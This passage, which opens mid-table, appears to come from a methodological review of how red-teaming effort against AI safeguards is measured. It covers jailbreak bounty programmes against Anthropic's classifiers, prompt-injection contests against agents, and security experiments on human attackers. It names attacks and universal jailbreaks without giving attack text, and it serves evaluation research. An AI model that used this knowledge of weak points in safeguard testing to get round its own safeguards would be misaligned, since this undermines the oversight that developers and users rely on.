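| Attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
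| Transferred attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning took 2.1 times as many attempts as the lowest. The researchers give no intervals, and each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the 95% interval for that ratio would be about 1.1 to 3.7, and differences between red-teamers would make it wider. The three middle levels are indistinguishable, so the data can't show whether each extra step of reasoning helped.

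Redwood had avoided quotas, but the OpenAI team set one of twenty successes per level. The team also reviewed successful attacks for diversity and severity, which probably made it harder to succeed repeatedly with one trick. Attempts per success may therefore reflect the effort of finding a new attack better than Redwood's minutes per break do, but they don't measure time. If the model takes longer to answer at higher levels, the hours per success could rise by more than 2.1 times, unless red-teamers use the wait to plan their next attempt.

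Zaremba and colleagues used the transferred attacks as a second test of the same question, one that holds the attacker's skill and effort fixed once the attacks exist. The success rate dropped from 36% to 19%, a difference of 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 31 if the attacks are independent. This supports the conclusion that the lowest level was weaker. But the levels did not face the same 80 attacks. Level 1 faced attacks that had beaten the four higher levels, while level 5 faced attacks that had beaten the four lower ones. If attacks had to be stronger to beat the higher levels, some of the drop comes from the attacks rather than the target.

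Even at the lowest level, most transferred attacks failed. Some may have worked the first time by luck, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Replaying each attack several times at the level where the red-teamer found it would have shown how much of the failure was due to chance.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies have compared versions of a system, or red-teamers with and without a tool, but usually with fewer controls. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. The defence converts untrusted text into an image before the model receives it. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models and chose whether to attack with the defence on or off. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model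 in at least one condition. The researchers then replayed the successful ones with the defence on and off.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the replayed attacks succeeded in 41 of 42 test cases without the defence and in 3 with it. With the defence, successes fell from 8 to 7 on GPT-5.5 and from 6 to 5 on Claude Opus 4.7.

Replaying the same attacks on both versions removes differences in skill, but the result depends on which version the experts developed the attacks against. If they worked only against the undefended version, their attacks would be suited to it, and the defence would look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with an automated attacker. In one of their benchmarks, attacks developed against the undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 failed once the defence was on, while a search against the defended version found an attack that worked in 10.7% of cases. The 144 hours also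 cover both conditions together, so the study gives no time-to-break for either.

A small trial with experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, varied the attackers' tool instead of the defence. Clarke (2026) describes the trial in *Beyond manual red teaming*, written on behalf of Faculty, the company that developed the tool. The tool, ARES, generates opening questions, simulates whole conversations with the target and scores them for risk, so that an expert can choose which ones to pursue. Seven biologists attacked Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B in two sessions, one with ARES and one with an ordinary chat interface. The order was counterbalanced, so some participants started with ARES and others started without it.

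Participants produced hundreds of conversations with ARES, compared with a median of five per session by hand, although some manual conversations ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in the models' willingness to help with hazardous aims.

The trial did not measure time-to-break, so this result does not show a speed-up of 50 or 100 times. A conversation that software runs in the background also takes much less of an expert's effort than one run by hand. More conversations mean more chances to see a bad answer, even if the average answer is no worse. Clarke warns that higher scores might partly reflect the evaluation setup, and leaves open whether the approach works on models with stronger safeguards. Counterbalancing was still the right choice, though seven people can't be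 split evenly between two orders.

In the *PersonaTeaming* (2026) user study, eleven practitioners worked for about ten minutes without assistance and then for about ten with a tool. Because the tool always came second, any improvement could be due to the tool or to the first ten minutes of practice. This matters less for learning what users think of a tool, but such a study can't measure how much time the tool saves.

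### How common randomisation and blinding are

The table summarises how these studies were set up. "Not described" means that the published account mentions no such step.

| Study | What differed | Order | Version hidden from attackers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, main test | Four classifiers | Random | Yes | Minutes per break |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Five reasoning levels | Random | Yes | Attempts per success |
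| Zhang and colleagues | Defence on or off | Attackers chose | No | Share of cases compromised |
| Clarke | Tool or chat interface | Counterbalanced | Not possible for the tool | Conversations and risk scores |
| *PersonaTeaming* | Tool or no tool | Fixed | Not possible for the tool | Users' experience |

Only two of the five both randomised the order and hid the version, and neither is from 2026. There may be others, especially inside companies, but the practice still seems rare. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 of which used human attackers. They list thirteen ways in which instructions and the surrounding exercises vary, including time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, but the list does not include random assignment or blinding. A review of instructions could miss such details, so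 this is only weak evidence about how many studies used them.

In simulations where an AI model did the attacking, the same researchers also found that the wording of the instructions mattered. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The comparison used only five instruction templates, which differed in other ways too, and people may respond differently from models. Still, rewriting the brief between versions adds a confounder, even if the test randomises the order. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them, alongside the results.

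Blinding is probably rare partly because most red-teaming is meant to find flaws rather than to compare systems. Sharma and colleagues' programme had that aim, and telling participants how the target worked made flaws easier to find. A developer can still blind participants in such a programme by describing the general design without revealing whether they are attacking the old system or the new one.

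Cost is a weaker reason not to run these comparisons. The experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues cost about $20,000 for 144 hours, or $139 an hour. If an old system takes seven hours to break and a new one takes fourteen, collecting 20 breaks of each would take 420 hours and cost about $58,000 at that rate. Seven people could finish in a week and a half. That sample would be barely large enough to distinguish a doubling from no change, but the expense is modest for a company that spends 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks in a single model. It is harder to find expert attackers who don't already know how to break the old system, because many of them learned their methods on it.

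## Experiments on human attackers in computer security

Researchers in computer security have studied people attacking networks and programs since the 1990s, and they too struggle to find experts who haven't seen the target before. The hours they measured don't apply to language models. But some of their experiments are larger than any of the AI comparisons, and show more clearly how attackers learn, how much they differ from one another and how much their instructions affect them.

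### Three phases of an attack

*Security intrusion process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) describes an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded their activity. From this and similar experiments, the researchers hypothesized that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and when they do it is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they succeed much more often. In the innovative attack phase, success becomes rare again, presumably because attackers have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones.

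Breaches during the standard phase were statistically equivalent, and the times between them seemed to follow an exponential distribution. Times have this distribution when the breach rate is constant, which means that an attacker who has worked for ten hours without success is no closer to a breach than one who has just started. Because engineers often use the same distribution for the failure of machine parts, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) suggest in a companion article, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, that methods from reliability engineering could apply to security.

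If the break rate is constant, dividing the total time by the number of breaches gives a reasonable estimate of the average time per breach, but the estimate is imprecise when breaches are few. For example, eight breaches averaging five hours each are compatible with a true average from about 2.8 to 11.6 hours.

The constant rate applies only to the middle phase, so an average over a whole attack depends on how much of each phase it includes, even when the team and the system are the same. Suppose a team spends 10 hours learning a system without breaking into it, then breaks in once every 5 hours for the next 40 hours, and once every 30 hours after that. The first break comes after 15 hours on average. A tester who stops the team after 50 hours counts about eight breaks, or 6.3 hours per break, but one who lets it continue to 110 hours counts about ten, or 11 hours per break.

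Comparisons between two systems can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a new defence doubles the average time per break in the standard phase from 5 hours to 10, and each system takes 10 hours to learn. The measured gain then depends on which of the two systems the team already knows.

| Team's knowledge | First break, old system | First break, new system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to both systems | 15 hours | 20 hours | 1.3 |
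| Knows both systems | 5 hours | 10 hours | 2.0 |
| Knows only the old system | 5 hours | 20 hours | 4.0 |

A red team that has worked with one developer for years is often in the situation shown in the last row. Even if the new system were no stronger than the old one, this team would need 15 hours instead of 5, and the developer could report a threefold improvement. Learning a system does slow real attackers down, but they only have to do it once, and they can share what they learn.

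The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold comparison probably also mixes phases, since using a known attack is standard-phase work but inventing a new one is not.

The three phases remain a hypothesis, and the main evidence comes from students. Professionals who already have their own tools and methods may get through the learning phase much faster, or skip it on a kind of system they know.

### Professional red-teamers on identical networks

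Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, in *The Tularosa Study*, describe what they believe was the largest controlled experiment of its kind on professional red-teamers. It tested decoys, which are fake machines that look real in a network scan but cannot be broken into. Each participant worked alone on an identical simulated company network with 50 real machines, under one of four conditions: 50 decoys added to the network, a warning that there might be deception on the network, both, or neither.

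Participants all had the same amount of time and the same attack laptop, which had hundreds of standard tools installed. They could ask in advance for other public tools, which the researchers gave to everybody. This removed most differences in equipment, although people who normally relied on expensive or private tools may have been hindered more than others. In their jobs, participants usually worked in groups of two or three on projects lasting one or two weeks, so working alone for a day was unusual for them.

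*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the 139 participants. People with neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits. The average was 4.8 with the warning alone, 2.3 with decoys alone and 1.9 with both. Thirteen people without decoys copied valuable files from the network, compared with six who had decoys, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. Decoys evidently hindered people, but the effect of the warning alone is less certain, because the researchers found no statistically significant difference between warned and unwarned people when there were no decoys.

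On networks with decoys, people who had received the one-sentence warning in their instructions first touched a decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not. But across all four conditions, warned people took longer to select their first real machine for attack (175 minutes compared with 129), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers think that many warned participants went looking for the deception, and one wrote of having wasted a lot of time on it. Red-teamers who know that a model has a new safeguard might likewise spend hours investigating it instead of attacking in the usual way.

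The smaller effects warrant caution. The researchers tested many measures and left out the non-significant results for lack of space, so the published list looks more consistent than the full set would. They also tried to give everyone in a session the same condition, which left only about four sessions per condition. A problem in one session could have affected much of the data for that condition, but the analysis treats participants as independent. The count of successful exploits also depends on how much participants chose to report. Some sent no messages during the day, and one sent 304.

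Professionals varied a great deal even with identical networks and tools. In each condition, the standard deviation of the amount of data participants sent was 1.2 to 1.3 times the mean. This variation partly reflects different ways of scanning a network, so it is not a measure of skill, but it suggests that two small teams of professionals could behave very differently by chance.

### What the Tularosa tests and second day can tell us

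The researchers also collected data that could help explain these differences. Participants completed tests of reasoning, working memory and creative problem-solving, as well as questionnaires on personality, experience and the previous night's sleep. The researchers expected the scores to correlate with performance, but their first analysis compared the participants with other groups of people, and the 2021 analysis compared the four conditions. The results therefore describe professional red-teamers but don't show which scores predict success.

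The professionals were less indecisive than the other groups and enjoyed difficult thinking more. Their scores on a reasoning test and a working-memory test did not differ significantly from those of college students, so these tests may not measure much of what makes professionals good at breaking into networks. On this evidence, an evaluator who wants to match two red teams on skill has little reason to match them on general reasoning.

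The study lasted two days, with a new variation of the network on the second. No group repeated its first-day condition.

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | No decoys, no warning | Decoys, no warning |
| B | No decoys, warning | No decoys, no warning |
| C | Decoys, no warning | No decoys, no warning |
| D | Decoys and warning | No decoys, no warning |

The researchers planned to compare each group's two days to measure, for example, the effect of decoys. But by the second day the attackers have had practice and may also be tired. Suppose decoys double the time a task takes and a day's practice cuts it by 20%. Group A, which faces decoys only on the second day, would take 60 minutes on the first day and 96 on the second, so decoys would seem to multiply the time by 1.6. Group C, which faces them only on the first day, would take 120 minutes and then 48, so decoys would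 seem to multiply it by 2.5.

Combining groups A and C solves this problem, because practice lowers one ratio and raises the other by the same factor. Their geometric mean, the square root of 1.6 × 2.5, is 2, which is the true effect. Together the groups form a crossover design, in which each attacker faces both versions and the order varies between attackers. Most developers who retest a system with the same team have only the equivalent of group A.

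The calculation assumes no carryover: the first day's condition does not affect performance on the second day. The researchers suspected that it might, and planned to check whether the effect of decoys persisted in group C after they were removed. Participants who met decoys on the first day may stay suspicious and work more slowly on the second, while practice makes them faster. A group that spent both days without decoys or a warning would have helped to separate the two effects. The 2021 results avoid the problem because they compare only the four first-day conditions.

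### Attacks on clear and obfuscated programs

People can inspect a program that runs on their own computer, so developers sometimes obfuscate the code, rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, tested two kinds of obfuscation on 74 students at four universities. One, renaming, replaces meaningful names in the code with meaningless ones. The other, opaque predicates, adds branches that the program never follows but a reader can't easily rule out.

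The students attacked a racing game and a chat program of similar size, in two sessions of up to two hours each. In each session they answered two questions about how the program worked and tried to make two unauthorised changes, such as giving a racing car unlimited fuel. In the first three experiments, each student attacked one program with clear code and the other with obfuscated code. Four groups worked in different orders, so practice did not always favour the same version. Because the two programs were different, nobody could repeat an answer from the first.

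The table gives the results for the unauthorised changes. The times are averages over correct changes only.

| Students | Obfuscation | Correct, clear code | Correct, obfuscated | Minutes, clear code | Minutes, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Master's | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| 22 PhD | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 16 Master's | Opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

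Renaming cut the success rate of the first group of Master's students from 83% to 40%, but the average time for a correct change rose by a factor of only 1.3, which was not statistically significant. The average time understates the effect of renaming because it excludes failures, and the people who found the obfuscated code hardest tended to fail. The number of correct changes per minute, which reflects both success and speed, fell by a factor of about 3.5 for both the Master's and the PhD students.

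Opaque predicates made correct changes slower but had no significant effect on success or on correct changes per minute. Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, later found a larger effect from a different obfuscation technique. They report that obfuscating a program's data cut students' successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth.

### How skill and order changed the obfuscation results

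The same data show that a comparison can be badly wrong if the attackers change between measurements. Master's students took 11.4 minutes to change clear code, and PhD students took 9.9 minutes to change renamed code. If a developer had timed the Master's students before adding the protection and the PhD students afterwards, the protected program would have looked slightly easier to break. If the PhD students had gone first, the time would have risen from 4.5 minutes to 14.8, a factor of 3.3. Within each group, the time rose by a factor of only 1.3 for the Master's students and 2.2 for the PhD students.

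Matching attackers by qualification would not have fixed this. In the table, one group of Master's students took 11.4 minutes and the other took 5.6 on the same two programs with clear code. The groups came from different universities and the samples were small, so the difference could be due to training, selection or luck.

More experienced students did better overall, but the researchers found no significant interaction between experience and obfuscation. On the questions about how the program worked, renaming increased the average time for a correct answer from 7.4 to 19.0 minutes for the Master's students and from 4.8 to 12.5 minutes for the PhD students, a factor of 2.6 in both cases. This suggests that a ratio measured with one group of attackers may apply to another, even if the times do not.

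That may not hold for the least experienced students. In two further experiments that compared the two kinds of obfuscation directly, Master's students got 15 of 20 recorded changes right and Bachelor's students got 2 of 38. Each group could have made up to 52 changes, so many of the Master's students may have run out of time, but 15 successes out of 52 is still far better than 2. The Bachelor's students succeeded too rarely to provide much time-to-break data. Some novices may be unable to succeed at all in the time they are willing to spend, rather than 10 or 40 times slower than experts.

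Students also answered questions about the program more efficiently in the second session, and improved more on clear code than on obfuscated code. The researchers conclude that earlier experience of such attacks is almost irrelevant against obfuscated code. If so, the gap between the two versions would be bigger for practised attackers than for beginners, and a single ratio could not describe the defence's effect on both.

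The interaction may have a simpler explanation. The researchers measured efficiency in correct answers per minute, which was already higher on clear code. If practice improves everyone's efficiency by 25%, it rises from 0.12 to 0.15 on clear code but only from 0.04 to 0.05 on obfuscated code, so the absolute gain is three times as large on clear code. An analysis on a log scale would distinguish the two explanations better. The evidence for the interaction was also borderline (p = 0.05), and the researchers found no significant order effect on the unauthorised changes.

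Ceccato and colleagues also looked at the fastest successful attack on each task, because one person who breaks a program can share the method with everyone. Among the PhD students, the fastest time on renamed code was longer than on the original code for four of the eight tasks, the same for one and shorter for three. On one task it rose from 1 minute to 10. The fastest time among a dozen or so people is a very noisy measure, especially when students record their own times to the nearest minute. Still, a defence can double the average time without reliably slowing the best attacker.

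### Active time and results

Time at the keyboard can be a poor measure of effort, though these experiments treat time as one. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They asked for at least ten hours' work and counted participants as active if they had typed within a three-minute window. Active time did not correlate with success. Some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results, while others kept investigating by hand as the scans ran.

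With only ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship between time and success could easily have gone unnoticed. Because people differ in how much of their work is typing, the result is better evidence about the measure than about effort.

The professionals made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, with an average of 6.9. Much of this spread could be due to luck rather than skill. If all ten had found weaknesses at the same constant rate, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.6. The actual figure was 3.6, so on this rough calculation about half of the variance is luck. An evaluator who picked the two best performers for the next test would probably see them do less well, even against the same kind of target.

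Preparation also differed. The participant with the highest overall score did a significant amount of reconnaissance before receiving the official test machine, which the researchers say sped up the later work. The recorded hours don't include that preparation.

Comparing people with AI agents adds another difficulty. The researchers gave their own agent, ARTEMIS, the same ten hours as the professionals, and one version came second overall. But ARTEMIS can work on several machines at once, and it ran an average of 2.8 subordinate agents at a time, so its ten hours may have contained nearly 30 hours of agent work. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have sent a subordinate agent to investigate immediately.

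### What attackers carry from one trial to the next

Two smaller studies show learning within a single test. Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, gave 48 people an hour to attack a simulated network of 40 machines. Even after a practice round, participants took longer on average over their first two attacks than over their attacks as a whole. The overall average includes those first two attacks, so the difference from the later ones must have been larger. The researchers suspect that people rushed as time ran short, which may explain some of the speed-up. The participants were not professional red-teamers, who might need less time to warm up.

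The other example involves one professional with seven years' experience. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) set this tester twelve short tasks, each on a separate virtual machine, as a human baseline for AI models. The tester solved nine without hints, but in one of these recognised a password from an earlier task, and the researchers mark that result as distorted. Had the tester not recognised it, the success rate might have been 67% instead of 75%. The tester had learned a fact that happened to be useful again, rather than becoming better at hacking in general.

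Researchers can remove this kind of knowledge by building matched versions of a target. In *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025) needed each expert to attack a network twice, once with an intervention meant to exploit a bias in the attacker's thinking and once without. They built two versions of each scenario, with similar difficulty but different content, network details or vulnerabilities. Each version came with and without the intervention, making four testbeds per study. Once the design was complete, two developers could do most of the building in two to four weeks.

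Each study had 34 participants. Three of the first four studies showed no order effects, and the other showed a small one on one of five measures. This is good evidence that matched versions prevent large practice effects, but small ones could have gone unnoticed. If the outcome had been time-to-break with a constant break rate, individual times would have varied so much by chance that only an average speed-up approaching a factor of two would have been detectable.

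Guarino and colleagues, who consider hacking contests a poor source of data on human performance, also had to keep less skilled participants moving. Their system sent hints at set times, disguised as messages from teammates. Almost everyone reached the stages the researchers wanted to study, although many still failed to achieve the final objective. Such hints would interfere with measuring time-to-break. If a hint arrives after 30 minutes and the attacker succeeds after 35, the evaluator knows only that the attacker would have needed more than 30 minutes without help.

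Matched versions would be harder to make for a language model. An evaluator could write two equally difficult sets of forbidden requests, so that red-teamers could not reuse particular answers. But a team that found a universal jailbreak with the first set could use it immediately on the second. To prevent that, the evaluator would need two sets of safeguards with different weaknesses but equal strength, and would first have to test them on other attackers to check that they match.

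## Records from hacking contests and public jailbreak competitions

Experiments on hired attackers are small because researchers have to pay and supervise every participant, while hacking contests attract hundreds or thousands of people. The usual format is capture the flag, in which each challenge hides a string of text, called a flag, behind a security puzzle. A server automatically checks the flags players submit, which leaves little room for argument about what counts as a break. Organisers now run similar contests with AI models as the targets.

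### When the clock starts

In September 2025 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, and Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, held a ten-day contest with eleven challenges in which players attacked AI applications. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the contest's logs. They record each time a player launched a copy of a challenge, and who solved each challenge and when, but not whether a player was thinking, sleeping or at work between these events.

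The median player took 13.6 hours to solve a first challenge when timed from the opening of the contest, but only 19 minutes when timed from their own first launch. The starting point changes the result by a factor of about 42, coincidentally the same as the UK AI Security Institute's headline ratio between two models.

Of the 217 players who solved anything, 68 took more than 24 hours from the opening, but only 11 took that long from their first launch. Most of the long tail in the times measured from the opening reflects people who started late, as Bozdemir and colleagues acknowledge, though they also suggest that it reflects a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers. The times measured from first launch still include idle time. The 11 slowest players more likely got stuck, went away and came back than spent a day and a night on one puzzle.

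Both medians leave out the 287 of 504 registrants who solved nothing. The published figures don't separate those who tried and failed from those who never began. If all 287 tried, including them would make the median time to a first solve undefined rather than 19 minutes, because fewer than half of the players solved anything.

### Why a bigger field solves sooner

Contest organisers often publish the time of the first solve for each challenge. This is the shortest time among all teams, so it tends to fall as more teams enter, even if the added teams are no more skilled than the rest. The table shows a typical first-solve time under two assumptions. The middle column is for teams that all have the same constant break rate and would take ten hours on average. The right-hand column is for teams whose times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of ten hours, where about two-thirds of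 teams take between 3.7 and 27 hours.

| Number of teams | Constant break rate | Log-normal times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 2.1 hours |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 23 minutes |

Nobody could read a puzzle and solve it in 36 seconds, so the middle column can't be right for large fields. But the first solve comes sooner in a bigger field under both assumptions. If a developer tested an old system with 100 teams and an equally strong new one with 1,000, the first break would come two to ten times sooner on the new one. If interest had faded and only ten teams had entered the second contest, the new system would have looked much stronger. Multiplying the first-solve time by the number of teams corrects for field size only if the break rate is constant and the same for every team.

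### Who solves what, and who drops out

The final challenge of the HackerOne contest was much harder than the rest, and 74 players solved it. Whether that is a high or low success rate depends on whom the evaluator counts in the total.

| Group | Size | Share who solved the final challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who registered | 504 | 15% |
| Solved at least one challenge | 217 | 34% |
| Launched the final challenge | 170 | 44% |
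| Solved all ten other challenges | 123 | 59% |

The last row follows from the published counts, which also imply that only 2 of the 47 other players who launched the final challenge solved it. Success on the easier challenges therefore predicted success on the hardest one very well, and psychometric models use patterns like this to separate skill from difficulty. But we can't tell from this how much of the difference is due to skill, because players who had solved ten challenges had also had more practice and may have had more free time.

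The contest was also too easy to distinguish among the best players. The median active player solved 10 of the 11 challenges, and 72 players solved all 11. Some of those 72 might have been ten times as fast as others on a difficult target, but they all got the same score.

Evidence on how experience affects solving times is weaker still, because contest logs rarely include players' backgrounds. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, surveyed people who had attempted the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. Of the 29 respondents they included, 45% called themselves intermediate, about a fifth beginners, about a fifth advanced and 14% experts. They estimated their solving times from memory, and some dropped out before finishing the questions about individual challenges. Those who stayed may well have been the ones who had solved a challenge.

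### Anthropic's bounty programme

Anthropic's first bug bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers lost people at each stage. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and used a language model to score most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. They invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. An estimated 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

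The estimate of 4,720 hours comes from counting every block of time in which a person sent at least one query. Suppose someone sends queries at 9:02, 9:04 and 9:50. These fall in two blocks whether the blocks last five minutes or half an hour, so the total is 10 minutes with the shorter blocks and 60 with the longer ones. The 60-minute total is closer to the truth if the person spent the gap planning the next attack rather than taking a break.

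Sharma and colleagues chose the block length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants. They paid $50 for each survey response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. But if everyone overstated their hours by a quarter, the total would be about a quarter too high, and the published interval would not reflect the error.

The interval does account for a lot of other error. The researchers resampled the survey responses 100,000 times to see how much the total varied, then checked the method on respondents they had held back. The usual 90% range was far too narrow. To include the true total of self-reported hours 90% of the time, they had to widen it to run from the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the resampled totals. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of the resulting interval, which seems sensible.

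### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a model guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. It also reports that 339 people passed the first level, so the participant count apparently excludes anyone who failed it.

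Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the four winners as teams, and the one that found the universal jailbreak had two members.

Participants in the demonstration spent a combined 3,700 hours and produced one universal jailbreak. The demonstration lasted a week, so the two people who found the jailbreak could not have spent more than 336 person-hours on it, even without sleeping. The total is therefore at least 11 times their effort. It measures all participants' work per universal jailbreak, and only very roughly, because there was just one.

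The bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours and the demonstration produced one in 3,700, but this doesn't establish that the system in the demonstration was weaker. The classifiers in the bounty programme were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Participants there usually had one chance to resubmit a report after feedback, while those in the demonstration could check their answers with an automatic grader as they worked. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the demonstration, and the first complete success came on the sixth. The money may have attracted better attackers or persuaded existing ones to keep going, or the jailbreak may have taken that long to find anyway.

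### Thirty hours or 1,736

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports bounty campaigns against four later systems. The first used separate classifiers for questions and answers, and the second judged each answer together with its question. The third and fourth added a first screen to reduce compute. A high-risk finding is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

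| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries | Self-reported hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 27, average of four universal attacks |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100, one universal attack |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 33, average for high-risk findings |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 30, the only finding |

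The production version is nearly four times as hard to break as the first system when measured by findings per query, but about equally hard when measured by self-reported hours. Those hours come only from people who succeeded, so they leave out all the work that led nowhere. The one successful attacker on the production version recalled spending 30 hours, while the researchers estimate from usage logs that all participants together spent 1,736 hours for that one success, 58 times as many.

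The researchers also note that the production version had the longest minimum discovery time of the four. As in the first-solve problem, the system with the fewest findings will tend to have the longest minimum even if it's no harder to break. If discovery times averaged 30 hours on every system and followed an exponential distribution, the fastest of 13 findings would take 2.3 hours on average, while a single finding would take 30. The researchers rely mainly on findings per query because they recognise that their time measures depend heavily on how much red-teaming each system received.

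The rate per query has problems too. Participants sent about 114 queries an hour to the production version, or about one every 30 seconds, so some were probably using scripts. A script that needs ten times as many queries to find the same weakness makes the system look ten times as strong. With only one finding, chance could also explain the result. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, a gap this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in seven.

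The researchers counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who used the programme for free access to the model. This filter is reasonable, but its effect depends on the target. A lenient classifier might refuse 4% of a person's queries, while a strict one might refuse 8% of the same queries. Only the strict system's total would then include that person's queries, and the larger total would lower its rate of findings. The filter could also exclude a very good attacker who is rarely blocked. The earlier programme's definition of an active participant has similar weaknesses.

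The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and removed the credit limit on queries. The samples and the larger reward probably helped people find attacks with fewer queries, while unlimited queries probably encouraged them to send more. It is unclear which effect was larger.

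The campaigns also missed some of the strongest attackers. No participant found an attack that made the two-stage system answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### A few people find most of the attacks

The largest contests have been for prompt attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, an average of about 31 successes each. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest, in which 464 participants had 8,648 successes,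 an average of about 19 each.

Few participants were close to these averages. Dziemian and colleagues found that contributions followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for a large share of the total, and they warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They don't quantify the share. In the textbook version of this distribution, a fifth of the people produce 80% of the output and the top 1% produce about half. If that version applied here, five people would have made over 4,000 of the successful attacks, and repeating the contest without them would cut successes by about half even if the models hadn't changed.

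In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report on a contest they ran with more than 500 participants and caution against using the average human attacker as a benchmark. Most attempts may come from inexperienced people or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average makes a system look safer than it is. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of model, task and defence. Only three people tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded on 75%. An evaluator could report the crowd's 100%, the best individual's 75% or the much lower average over all attempts. These figures measure different things, and the average over attempts depends most on who took part.

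### Defences that seemed to help attackers

In the same contest, Nasr and colleagues set several tasks twice, once with a defence and once without. One defence was PromptGuard, a filter that tries to detect malicious instructions in the material a model reads. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. The share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.5% to 8.9% for Grok 4. With another filter, from the company Protect AI, the success rate rose for four models and stayed at zero for two.

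A filter that only blocks text should not make any particular attack more likely to work, so the increase probably came from differences between the attackers or their submissions. Perhaps better players attempted the defended version, or people reused attacks that had already worked on the undefended one. Participants didn't know that some versions had a defence, so blinding alone did not prevent the problem. A developer who compared only these two rates would have concluded that the filter was harmful.

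Players in contests choose their own targets, which can bias success rates. In the HackerOne contest, 47 of the 217 active players never launched the final challenge, and none of those 47 had solved all ten of the others. If everyone had been required to try it, the success rate would almost certainly have been lower. Dziemian and colleagues also let people switch freely between models and scenarios, and attackers could adapt what worked on one model to another.

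The order in which targets appear matters for the same reason. The organisers of the spring 2025 contest added OpenAI's o3 model late and warn that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it. By then, participants had spent weeks developing attacks, and attacks in the contest often transferred between models, especially models from the same developer. Unlike the earlier systems, which also faced beginners, a system added late faces experienced attackers from the start.

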